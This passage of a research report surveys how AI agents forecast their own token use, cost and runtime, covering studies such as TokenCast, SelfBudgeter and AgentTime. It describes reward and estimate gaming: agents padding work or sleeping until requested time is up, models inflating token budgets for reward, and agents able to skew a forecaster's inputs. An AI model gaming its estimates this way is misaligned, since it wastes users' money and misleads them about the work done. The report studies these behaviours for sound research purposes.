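The skill also transferred poorly between tasks. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on the puzzle and tested it on search, or the reverse, it kept only 17% to 36% of its reward. In two of the three trials, none of the model's ranges contained the true cost, so its remaining reward came from recognizing impossible runs. A developer would probably need training records for each kind of work.

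### Estimates that an agent can make come true

An agent that estimates its own unfinished work can adjust the work to match the estimate, which was impossible with the puzzle runs because they were over before the model saw them. Suppose the agent expects to need between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. If it gives that range and then uses 2,000, it scores nothing, because the width of the range equals the number of tokens used. If it instead says "2,990 to 3,010", finishes the job, and runs unnecessary checks until it has used 3,000 tokens, it scores 0.99. The agent could also give a low estimate and cut the work short, perhaps by skipping tests. If the reward also depends on success, padding is safer, since cutting work risks failure. Time may be even easier to pad, because an agent can sleep until the requested time is up, which *AgentTime* (2026) records as a separate outcome.

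*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to state a token budget for a math problem and then answer within it. The reward allowed some difference between the budget and the length of the answer. Among correct answers, those with lengths at the bottom of the permitted range received the highest reward.

With a tolerance of 50%, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earned 0.75 if the model stated a budget of 1,000, but the full 1.0 if it stated 2,000. During training, the models learned to match budget and answer length, then began inflating the budget. With a small fixed tolerance, the budget quickly collapsed to the length of the answer, and the models didn't learn how many tokens the problem needed.

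Li and colleagues partly guarded against inflated budgets. If the original model had already solved a problem, the trained model lost 0.4 for stating a budget above the length of that earlier answer. But if the earlier answer was 3,000 tokens long, a model that needed 1,000 could still state 2,000 without a penalty, and problems that the original model had got wrong had no ceiling. To address this, the researchers started with a large tolerance and shrank it steadily during training. The smaller of the two models they trained then gave answers 61% shorter on average, with similar or better accuracy. The pressure to cut work was useful here because the original model had been writing far more than it needed.

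Forecasting theory explains why a better formula may not solve the problem. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its real belief. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes the forecaster can't influence the event. Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that without this assumption, the rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the report with the highest expected score then generally differs from the forecaster's real belief. For yes-or-no predictions, they show that rules can be designed to make this difference arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence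 is limited. They also prove that this is impossible for predictions with more than two possible outcomes, such as token counts.

A user may not mind if the agent treats its estimate partly as a promise. Someone who is told a job will cost $3 and gets a good result for $3 can plan around the estimate. But if the job needed only $1, the user has paid three times what was necessary, and the waste doesn't show up in the agent's record of accurate estimates.

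### What a recorded run leaves out

Scoring a model's estimates against a recorded run removes the incentive to pad or cut the work to match an estimate. If the run used another 1,000 tokens after turn five, that number stays the same whatever the model answers, so the model can improve its score only by predicting more accurately.

But the recorded run is only one way the work could have continued. From the same point, the agent might have finished in 600 tokens or needed 1,800. An estimate of 500 to 700 tokens would count as wrong if the recorded run was the longer one. Researchers could run the agent several times from the same point and score the estimate against all the results, but this would take more compute.

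Records of old runs also go out of date if further training changes how the agent works, because they no longer show what resources its work will use.

A replay also can't show how giving an estimate affects the work. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents in a simulated web shop say how far along they were before each action. A DeepSeek model's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the agent recorded a color as selected when it was only available, and put its progress at 80%. This mistaken assessment then became part of the text the agent used to choose its next action.

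In live use, many runs end before anyone learns their true cost. If an agent predicts at most 40 steps and the user stops it after 15, nobody knows whether the prediction was right. Counting every stopped run as a miss would make future predictions too cautious, and ignoring these runs would hide real misses.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) proposes a method that predicts an upper limit on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed. The method continues some of the stopped runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, to find misses, which are runs whose limit was too low. If it continues one stopped run in five, it counts each miss as five. For example, if the limit was too low in 10 of 100 stopped runs, the method would find about two of those misses and count them as 10. It then raises future limits if misses are too common and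 lowers them if they are too rare. In tests that included software engineering, coverage came closer to the researchers' target than with a simpler correction, and the limits were tighter.

The sandbox runs use resources too, and some work, such as negotiating with a supplier, is hard to continue in isolation. The predictions come from a statistical model outside the agent, so padding isn't a concern.

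### Training live estimates

A limited search found no 2026 study that trained an agent to estimate, partway through a task, how many more tokens or how much more money it would need. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to spread a given budget over a run, but an agent can learn to do that without learning to predict how much a task will use. The closest studies train models to estimate progress or the chance of success during the run.

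After simple prompting gave disappointing results, Ma and colleagues trained small Qwen models to estimate their progress during a task, then reassess every step given the final outcome. The reward was higher when the estimates made during the task agreed with those made afterwards. Success in the web shop was 6 to 12 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, depending on the size of the model. The same model makes both sets of estimates, so they could agree and still be wrong, although having the outcome makes this less likely. Progress also doesn't convert directly into cost. An agent that is 80% done after 20,000 tokens will need another 5,000 only if the remaining work uses tokens at the same rate.

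Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7B model to state at every step how likely its current run was to succeed. It practiced on simulated household tasks, with six attempts at each. For a stated probability *c*, the calibration part of the reward was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Before training, the gap between stated confidence and the real success rate averaged 0.42. Training reduced it to below 0.12 without lowering task success.

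This agent could also have made its predictions come true, by stating 0% and failing on purpose, which earns a perfect calibration score. The reward for completing the task discourages that. Leaving aside some smaller terms, an agent that tries its best, succeeds with probability *p* and says so honestly can expect

*p* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*²,

while one that fails on purpose gets exactly 1. Trying always pays more, but on a task with a 10% chance of success the advantage is only 0.01.

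The model mostly learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what a user needs to know when deciding whether to let a run continue. In a separate test on recorded runs, Hathidara found that a simple predictor using only the step number and output length did better than the trained model's stated confidence in two of three settings.

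The same setup might work for estimates of resource use. With six attempts at each task, a trainer could score the estimate made at the start of each attempt against the resources the other five used. Padding an attempt would then not improve its own score.

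## Forecasting an agent's cost with a separate statistical model

A separate statistical model can forecast an agent's resource use, so the agent doesn't have to. The harness already records what every run uses, and the model can learn from those records how the early part of a run relates to its final total.

The simplest method is to average similar past runs. *JS²* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many steps an agent has left, so that a busy server can prioritize jobs that are nearly finished. If the agent has written a plan, the system subtracts the steps already taken from the number planned. Otherwise, it finds past runs of the same kind that had reached the same step with similar signs of errors, retries or completion, and averages how many more steps they took. If three such runs took another 4, 6 and 14 steps, the estimate is 8. The estimates put 84.1% of pairs of jobs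 in the right order, and scheduling depends more on the order than on the exact numbers.

The number of steps is a poor measure of cost, because an agent rereads more text in later calls than in earlier ones. *Chimera* (2026), another scheduling system, forecasts how many tokens a group of agents still has to write, but this also leaves out the text they reread. When Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to repair software, 99% of its tokens were input. Their system, TokenCast, forecasts input and output together, which requires tracking how the context grows.

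### Three numbers for a stretch of work

TokenCast describes any stretch of a run with three numbers: *n*, the number of calls; *g*, how much longer the context is at the end than at the start; and *b*, the tokens used beyond rereading the starting context. If the stretch starts with a context of *L* tokens, its total use is

*n* × *L* + *b*.

In the sixty-call example from the start of this report, the context begins at 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000. The first thirty calls read 1,170,000 tokens, of which 30 × 10,000 = 300,000 is the starting context, so *b* is 870,000. They leave the context 60,000 tokens longer. The next thirty calls start at 70,000 tokens and read 2,970,000, but their three numbers are the same, because the agent does the same work from a longer starting point. (The example ignores output, which *b* would normally include.)

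To join stretch A to the stretch B that follows it, note that B starts with a context of *L* + g_A tokens. The two totals are therefore

A: n_A × *L* + b_A

B: n_B × (*L* + g_A) + b_B

and their sum is

(n_A + n_B) × *L* + b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A.

The calls and the context growth add up, but *b* for the whole is b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A. For the two halves of the example, that is 870,000 + 870,000 + 30 × 60,000 = 3,540,000. Adding 60 × 10,000 for the starting context gives 4,140,000, the total found earlier.

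The last term, 1,800,000 tokens, is the number the agent uses in the second half to reread text added in the first, and it exceeds the first half's total use. Small forecasting errors also compound. Suppose the forecaster predicts that the first half will add 50,000 tokens instead of 60,000, and that the second half will take 25 calls instead of 30. It will then predict that rereading the second half's starting context takes 25 × 60,000 = 1,500,000 tokens, when the true figure is 30 × 70,000 = 2,100,000. During training, TokenCast therefore gives more weight to errors in context growth when many calls follow, and to errors in the number of calls when the context is long.

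In one recorded run, Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document and save the answer in a file. It worked out the answer in the first call but failed to save it because a file with that name already existed. It then made five more calls to inspect and replace the file and check the result. The six calls used 6 × 129,714 + 9,181 = 787,465 tokens, 83% of them after the agent had its answer. TokenCast's forecast rose from 526,000 tokens at the start to 835,000 after the failed save.

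### Training on past runs

TokenCast uses LightGBM, a standard method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs include the wording of the task, the size of recent calls, the results of recent tool use, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list, and how many calls have passed without progress.

The system forecasts the remaining tokens in two ways. A direct forecast predicts the total, while a joined forecast predicts the three numbers for the next stretch and for the rest of the run, then joins them. Another model combines the two forecasts. On GPT-5.4's software repairs, Ouyang and colleagues compared each version with always guessing the median of past runs. Once calls had finished, the direct forecast had 72% of the median's error, the joined forecast 66%, and the combination 62%. Most of the improvement therefore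 came from training on records, with a smaller gain from the joining rule. Before the run started, the joined forecast was slightly worse than the direct one.

After each call, TokenCast forecasts how many more tokens the run will use and adds the tokens already used. It makes about 20 forecasts in a typical software repair, which take 33 milliseconds in total, while the median GPT-5.4 run lasts 129 seconds.

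In one example, GPT-5.4 was fixing a bug in xarray, a Python library. TokenCast's first forecast was 195,000 tokens. After the fourteenth call, when a script failed because of an incompatible version of another library, the forecast rose to 282,000. The agent found a workaround in its next call, and the forecast fell to 252,000. The run used 243,000 tokens in total. The agent used 38% of them after the workaround succeeded, while reviewing its changes and preparing to submit them.

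### Before the start and during the work

Ouyang and colleagues recorded 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models in two harnesses. The tasks were 144 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 32 each of search questions, multiple-choice exam questions and questions about long documents. The team kept all runs of a task together when splitting the data, so TokenCast was never tested on a task it had trained on.

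TokenCast was compared with the agents' own estimates and with three methods originally designed to predict the length of a single reply. The baseline for each of the 24 combinations of task set and model was whichever of these had the smallest error. For forecasts made before the task started, TokenCast's error was on average 2.2% higher than the baseline's. For forecasts made after calls had finished, it was on average 27.8% lower, and it was lower in all 24 combinations.

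The table gives the average error in tokens on the software repairs.

| Method | GPT-5.4, before the start | GPT-5.4, during the run | Claude Opus 4.6, before the start | Claude Opus 4.6, during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 | 171,000 | 133,000 |
| Agent's own estimate | 152,000 | 126,000 | 139,000 | 122,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 | 151,000 | 89,000 |

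Before the run started, the agent's own estimate was closer than TokenCast's in 13 of the 24 combinations. TokenCast had only the task description and the configuration, while the agent could look through the files. During the run, the agents made poor use of what they had seen. GPT-5.4's estimates of the remaining tokens were only 3% closer than the median, which uses no information from the run.

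The prompt may have helped the agents with the estimates they made before starting, because it explained how rereading adds to the total, unlike the prompt in the original self-prediction test. The models were also newer, so the better results can't be credited to the explanation alone. But GPT-5.4, Opus and Gemini ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have improved their estimates.

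### Ranges that are usually right

TokenCast trains separate models to predict the low and high ends of a range. The true total should fall below the low end 5% of the time and above the high end 5% of the time. TokenCast then checks these ranges on tasks set aside from training, measures how far the true totals fall outside them, and widens both ends to correct for the misses. If the first range is 200,000 to 400,000 tokens and the correction is 50,000, the final range is 150,000 to 450,000. The low end never goes below what the agent has already used.

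The target was for the predicted ranges to contain the true total 90% of the time. Before the run, TokenCast's ranges did so 82.0% of the time, and the agents' own ranges did so 52.7% of the time. During the run, the figures were 91.2% and 77.0%.

TokenCast's ranges were also much wider. Before the task started, they averaged 752,500 tokens in width, compared with 354,300 for the agents' ranges. The average GPT-5.4 software repair used about 476,000 tokens, so a range as wide as TokenCast's would be little help to someone deciding whether to approve a repair. The extra width did make the misses smaller, though. The published scores imply that the true total fell on average about 40,000 tokens outside TokenCast's ranges and 149,000 outside the agents', counting a miss as zero when the range contained the total.

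The comparison favors TokenCast because the researchers didn't widen the agents' ranges in the same way. A harness with records of past estimates could easily do this. Widening them would probably remove much of the difference in coverage, though not TokenCast's advantage in accuracy during the run.

### New tasks, models and harnesses

TokenCast is much less accurate in areas it wasn't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on published records of agents doing tasks in nine areas and tested it on records from a tenth. During the run, its error was 1.47 times that of the agents' own estimates. The ratio fell to 0.91 after training on ten tasks from the new area, and to 0.85 with twenty.

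Changing the harness caused similar problems. When TokenCast had trained on runs in the OpenHands harness, its error during other OpenHands runs was 75% of the error from predicting the median. This rose to 96% when it had trained only on runs in another harness. The two harnesses gave agents different tools and instructions, so some of the patterns TokenCast learned from the other harness presumably didn't hold in OpenHands.

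Applying TokenCast to an unfamiliar model was also difficult. Its error in predicting the next call's total tokens was 2% higher than the median baseline's with no examples from that model, and 5% lower with twenty tasks. This prediction is fairly easy because the harness already has the length of the input. TokenCast didn't beat the median at predicting the output tokens left in the whole run, even with twenty tasks.

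Other changes reduced accuracy less. With GPT-5.4's reasoning turned off, the forecasts of remaining tokens were as accurate as those from a version trained with reasoning off. Training on shorter repairs and testing on the longest fifth raised the error by at most 8% compared with random splits.

The twenty tasks can be ordinary jobs, so collecting the records needn't cost anything extra. But a company would have to repeat at least part of the process whenever it adopted a new model or harness, and its first few forecasts would be unreliable.

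The researchers also turned off compaction and sub-agents in the tests, though both are common in real harnesses. The joining rule can handle compaction, since *g* is negative when the context gets shorter, but TokenCast has not been trained to predict when compaction will happen.

### From tokens to money

TokenCast predicts the total number of tokens, but Bai and colleagues point out that runs with the same total can differ widely in cost. At Fable 5.2's prices, ignoring the cost of writing to the cache, a million-token run costs about $0.60 if 1% of the tokens are output and the rest are read from the cache. If 5% are output, it costs about $2.19. A forecaster could predict cached input, new input and output separately, but the study didn't test this.

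### Reading the length of an answer from inside the model

A forecaster with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs of how much more the model will write. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small open models. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict how many tokens remained in the answer.

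Even before the model wrote anything, its hidden states contained some information about the length of the answer. On ordinary questions, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on school math problems, the probe's error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 from guessing the median.

Some of that error was unavoidable, because the model's answers to the same question varied in length. When the researchers drew ten answers to each question, each answer differed from the median of the other nine by an average of 35 tokens. Some of the probe's success came from simple clues. A formula based only on the length and wording of the question had an error of 50.5 tokens, achieving about half the probe's improvement over the median baseline.

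The probe's estimate can also rise while the model is writing. In math answers by Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. At comparable points elsewhere, it fell by about one token. The probe may have detected that the model was about to do more work, or it may have learned only that long passages tend to follow the word. Merzouk and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

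The researchers also shifted Llama's hidden states in the direction the probe had found. This changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283, without much effect on how natural the text was. The result shows that the direction can influence length, but not that it normally affects when the model stops.

The probe doesn't predict the cost of an agent's task, only when the current reply will end. An agent's reply often ends with a request for a tool, and what the agent does next depends on a result that doesn't exist yet, such as whether a test passes. Even perfect predictions of every reply's length would be little help in estimating the total, since most of the tokens are input.

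Ouyang and colleagues tried something close to this. They compared TokenCast with two methods that use hidden states, retrained to predict the tokens remaining in the whole task. For Qwen3.8-27B, these were the agent's own hidden states. On software repairs, the two methods had average errors of 171,000 and 176,000 tokens, compared with 198,000 for predicting the median and 124,000 for TokenCast. Both methods received at most about 2,000 tokens at a time, so hidden states from the full context might have worked better.

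Most users couldn't apply the method because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers access to their models' hidden states. Merzouk and colleagues also excluded any answer that reached the 1,024-token limit, which removed 31% of Llama's test answers on the set with the longest reasoning. Their results therefore don't show whether a probe could spot an answer that would run far too long, which would matter most for controlling costs.

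### The agent's estimate or a separate forecast

Bai and colleagues favor self-prediction partly because it needs no extra model, training or infrastructure. A user can ask for an estimate on the first day, even for a kind of job with no recorded runs. An estimate made before the work starts is likely to be about as accurate as TokenCast's.

Once the work is under way, a separate forecaster is more accurate than asking a language model for estimates, if it has suitable records, and it uses hardly any resources. In a replay of recorded runs under spending limits, asking GPT-5.4 for a new estimate after every call used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, more than the repair work used before each run ended or was stopped. Asking every ten calls would use far fewer tokens, but the estimates would still be poor.

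The harness could also combine the two approaches by getting one estimate from the agent before the task starts and using a separate forecaster after that. Or it could give the agent's first estimate to the forecaster as another input. Their errors may partly cancel, because the agent has looked at the files and the forecaster is fitted to the outcomes of past runs. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test a combination.

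A separate forecaster also makes it harder for an agent to manipulate the estimate, because the agent doesn't write the number. But the agent still influences some of the inputs. The number of items left on its to-do list was one of the three most important inputs to TokenCast's forecasts during a run. If training rewarded an agent for low forecasts, or if a high forecast meant it had to ask for permission, the agent could learn to write shorter lists. Leaving the list out of the inputs would prevent this but probably make the forecasts less accurate. Call sizes and test results are harder to fake, though an agent can still change them by working differently.

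## Predicting how long a task will take

A token forecast helps users estimate what a job will cost, but users waiting for an agent also want to know how many minutes it will take. Even a perfect token forecast isn't enough to predict that, because two runs that use the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time.

### Why tokens don't give the time

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the time an agent takes as

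total time = Σ (generation time + tool time),

with one term for each step. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls and writes 300 tokens in each, at 80 tokens per second. The writing takes 75 seconds. If every tool responds in two seconds, the job takes just under two minutes. If three of the calls run a twenty-minute test suite, it takes more than an hour, although the agent has written no more.

The speed at which a model writes also varies. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) expresses generation time as the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token, and that rate depends on the hardware and how busy it is. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-center processor, 8 through a provider's API with network delays, or 20 on a home computer. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to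 2.5 times the output speed for a higher price. That would shorten the two-minute job by more than a third but make almost no difference to the hour-long one.

A model has no direct way to tell whether its last reply took two seconds or two minutes unless the text it receives includes a clock reading. Most agents can run a command that gives the time, but they can only use it to measure time that has already passed, not to find out how long the next test will take or how long the provider's queue will be.

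Tool speed affects which model is best for a deadline. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3 models of different sizes play four text adventure games with artificial delays after each move. With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8B model beat the 14B and 32B models at one game because it was faster. With delays of about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the 32B model did best in all four games.

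### Early tests on short tasks

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. Most tasks needed a single reply, such as a short program, a summary or an essay, and took between 1 and 90 seconds. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Garikaparthi's main finding, that estimates were 4 to 7 times too long, applies only to the two OpenAI models. The small models' median estimates were 55% and 78% of the true time, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with it.

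GPT-5's estimates tended to be longer for longer tasks, with a correlation of 0.55. To find out whether the model was only judging how hard a task looked, Garikaparthi selected 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder took less time. For example, a beginner's programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while the supposedly trivial task of swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of the 11 pairs.

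A model that guessed would do that badly about 3% of the time. But four models took the test, and if all of them were guessing, at least one would score that low about 12% of the time. The other three got about half the pairs right. Some pairs were also nearly tied, such as one whose tasks took 8.3 and 8.4 seconds. With randomly chosen pairs, where the gaps were larger, the models were right almost every time. So the test suggests that GPT-5 relied on apparent difficulty, which usually works, not that it couldn't tell long tasks from short ones.

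The models also failed to allow for their own reasoning. Qwen3-8B writes three to five times as many tokens with its thinking mode on, yet its median estimate fell from 78% of the true time to 59%. GPT-5's median estimate was 7.8 times too long at minimal reasoning effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes GPT-5's smaller error at high effort to the longer reasoning, which brought the real time closer to the estimate, and not to better self-knowledge.

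GPT-5 also overestimated how long it would take on six small agent tasks. It finished each in 41 to 75 seconds, after predicting 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o ran for 609 to 616 seconds on four of the tasks, three of which it had underestimated. Those four times are so close that a time limit may have stopped the runs.

### Forecasts by current agents

*AgentTime*, a benchmark by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, tests newer agents on much longer work. It has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, software projects, office work and reproducing published research. The researchers asked each agent how many minutes a task would take. In a separate session, they gave the agent the same task without a time limit and measured how long it took. Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort.

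| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median runtime | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical error factor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Average ratio of forecast to runtime | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |

The typical error factor is the geometric mean of the forecasts' q-errors, the ratio of the larger number to the smaller that Leis and colleagues used to score query planners. Suppose an agent forecasts 15, 10 and 45 minutes for three tasks that take 5, 20 and 10. The forecasts are wrong by factors of 3, 2 and 4.5, so the typical error factor is

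(3 × 2 × 4.5)^(1/3) = 27^(1/3) = 3.

Unlike the typical error factor, the last row of the table reflects the direction of the errors. For the same three tasks, the ratios of forecast to runtime are 3, 0.5 and 4.5, and their geometric mean is about 1.9.

Sol has the largest error, but much of it is consistent overestimation that a harness could correct. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing Sol's forecasts by three would reduce its typical error from 3.8 to about 2.6. A similar correction would barely help Fable or Astra, whose forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

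Some of the error comes from differences between runs of the same task. If runtimes vary as much as the costs of Kimi K3's repeated bug fixes did, even a perfect forecaster would have a typical error of about 1.26, far below 2.6.

Fable's and Sol's forecasts did rise roughly in line with the length of the task. When a task took ten times as long, their forecasts were typically about eight times as long. Older agents did much worse in a preliminary study, where the job was to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for most programs. Opus seemed well calibrated because its runs averaged 85 minutes, but GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were typically four times too long.

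In another preliminary study on these programs, letting agents read the documentation or try out the program before forecasting didn't consistently help. For Sol, more information led to longer forecasts. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a post about an earlier version of the work, reports that errors were worst on short tasks and that forecasts came close to the actual time only for tasks lasting several hours.

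### Using a forecast as a time limit

A time limit that is too short can ruin an agent's work. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) measured this with three coding agents that wrote software tests. With a 60-second limit, 10.5% of the Java tests ran successfully, compared with 92.4% with a 600-second limit. Agents given the longer limit didn't use ten times the resources, because they could stop when they had finished.

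If a harness had used the agents' forecasts as time limits in AgentTime, it would have cut off about a third of Fable's and Astra's runs and a sixth of Sol's. Letting 95% of Fable's runs finish would require a limit about five times the forecast, again assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A 15-minute forecast would then mean a limit of about 80 minutes, which would eventually stop a runaway job but be little help to a user deciding when to come back.

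### Keeping to a requested time

A user can also ask an agent to work for a set time, such as spending an hour improving a program. In a separate experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for "a full" number of minutes or hours. Each task had three requested durations, each typically four times the last, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

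| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the request | 4% | 63% | 39% |
| Typical deviation from the request | 2.86 times | 1.18 times | 1.77 times |
| Increase in runtime when the request is 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 12.1 times | 5.0 times |

Astra was typically off by a factor of 2.9 when it forecast its own runtime, but by a factor of only 1.18 when it had a duration to meet. Meeting a duration is easier in one important way, because an agent can keep checking the clock and stop when the time is up, without knowing how much work the task requires.

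Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It also tended to think before first checking a clock, and to count time only from that check. On one chemistry question, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. That run used the Codex harness, but changing the harness generally made much less difference than changing the model. On open-ended work, such as writing a program that can always be improved, Fable's runtime followed the requested time much more closely.

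### Sleeping until the time is up

An agent can meet a requested duration without doing useful work the whole time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished an agent task on time. In 14, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. In another 24, it rechecked earlier work. It was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end in only 11. Sol slept at the end of three of its 13 on-time runs, and Fable was still working at the end of all four of its on-time runs. The samples are small and come mostly from three of the 18 benchmarks.

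Fable also filled time on at least one exam question. It was asked to take 75 seconds, had an answer after about 20, and then kept calling the clock until the time had passed.

Rechecking may find a mistake, but for nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same on its longest request as on its shortest. Scores rose on only about a quarter. On one computer-use task, though, Fable's score rose from 36% with a 15-minute request to 100% with a one-hour request. Filling the time can also be expensive, even when the user is willing to wait. At list prices, Astra's 666 runs would have cost about $12,000, or $18 each.

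Sleeping would also let an agent make its own runtime forecast come true, and some training methods already reward agents for using all their time. Ma and colleagues give a correct answer a bonus proportional to

sin(π/2 × time used ÷ time limit),

and no reward at all if the answer is late. An answer that uses half the time earns 71% of the bonus, and one that uses all of it earns the full amount. The aim is to make models use spare time for more reasoning, but the formula pays the same for waiting.

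### Estimating time already spent

Estimating how long a task took should be easier than forecasting it, because the record of the run is in the agent's context. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this on 23 tasks by asking agents how long their finished runs had taken. They repeated the question with less and less information about time.

The agents were fairly accurate with the ordinary record, and Sol's typical error factor was 1.07. That record contained many clues, such as file dates, log entries and test reports that gave times in seconds. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit clues, Sol's error rose to 5.38. The errors for Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6, which was nearly twice Fable's earlier error and 2.5 times Astra's.

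Timestamps may not explain the whole change, because the final version of the record also left out the model's hidden reasoning, which might have shown how much work it had done. This would matter most for exam questions, where an agent can think for minutes and then write only a few visible words. Without those questions, the errors were much smaller, at 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

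Counting the visible events in a transcript can estimate runtime as well as asking the agent. In a preliminary study of 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, the event count had a correlation with runtime of 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, compared with 0.86 and 0.48 for the agents' own reports. Garikaparthi's models, which had no timestamps, were often far off. GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for some runs that took ten minutes.

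A harness that keeps a timer can avoid this problem by adding the elapsed time to the context. When the agents had a tool that reported the elapsed time, their answers were almost exact.

### Why time runs high and tokens run low

The overestimates of time look odd beside the finding of Bai and colleagues that agents underestimate their tokens. The two errors can coexist, because a forecast of time depends on speed as well as on the amount of work. If tool time is small,

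forecast time ÷ true time = (forecast tokens ÷ true tokens) × (assumed seconds per token ÷ true seconds per token).

Suppose an agent expects to write half as many output tokens as it actually will, but forecasts three times the true time. Its implied time per token is then six times too high. Agents probably don't forecast time by multiplying tokens by time per token, but the example shows how they can underestimate the number of tokens and still overestimate the time.

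Garikaparthi and the web page *coding agents sense of time* both suggest that models may draw on human durations in their training text, where people write that a feature took a day or a report took a week. This would explain why a model predicts minutes for a task that takes it seconds. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but even an optimistic human estimate can be far too long for an agent.

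Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested part of this idea in about 4,100 short sessions by asking about either the model's own time or a skilled human professional's. Fable 5 estimated about four times as long for the professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs code in the Lua language, Fable 5 predicted 240,000 minutes for a person and 480 for itself. So the models don't simply repeat human durations. They may start from a human duration and reduce it too little, but the researchers say their results don't distinguish between possible causes.

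Agents may underestimate their token use because they don't account for how often the harness resends the context. With caching, resending probably adds much less to the time than to the token count, so this mistake would lead to a large underestimate of tokens but not of time. It can't be the whole explanation, because agents also underestimate their output tokens, which resending doesn't affect. They may also expect fewer failed attempts and repairs than they make.

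Models also don't always overestimate time. The two small models in Garikaparthi's test more often underestimated it, as did GPT-4o on most of its ten-minute runs. The direction of the error may depend partly on how fast the model runs. A 15-minute forecast for a job that takes 6 minutes would become an underestimate if slow servers stretched the job to 40. The studies of time and tokens also used different models, tasks and prompts. A better test would ask the same agents to estimate both time and tokens on the same tasks, and tell some of them their writing speed and typical tool times.

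### Leaving the clock to the harness

Some developers avoid the problem by discouraging estimates. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a reproduction of that harness's standing instructions, tells the model to plan without time estimates. Users avoid misleading estimates but get no forecast.

Garikaparthi recommends that harnesses record how long each kind of task takes and look up that time when they need an estimate. A harness could also estimate the time by dividing the expected output tokens by the model's recent speed and adding the recorded time for each tool. If the last five runs of a test suite took between 19 and 22 minutes, the next will probably take about 20. The harness still has to estimate how many times the agent will run the tests, and the agent's understanding of the task could help with that.

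## Planning with priced tools and a fixed budget

Many paid tools have published prices, so an agent can look up the cost of a call before making it, whereas it has to estimate how long a test suite will take. Even when it knows the prices, the agent can overspend by choosing the wrong sequence of calls.

Suppose an agent needs a company's latest accounts. It can run a $1 search for the company's registration number, then buy the accounts for $6 from a service that requires the number. Or it can pay $3 for a lookup that returns a document code, then download the accounts for $2. The first route costs $7 and the second costs $5. An agent that always takes the cheapest next step will start with the $1 search. Even if it then switches to the other route, it will spend $6 in total.

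An agent choosing between two routes only has to add up the price of each before it starts. There may be far more routes to compare when it has many tools that can replace one another or be combined.

### Finding the cheapest plan

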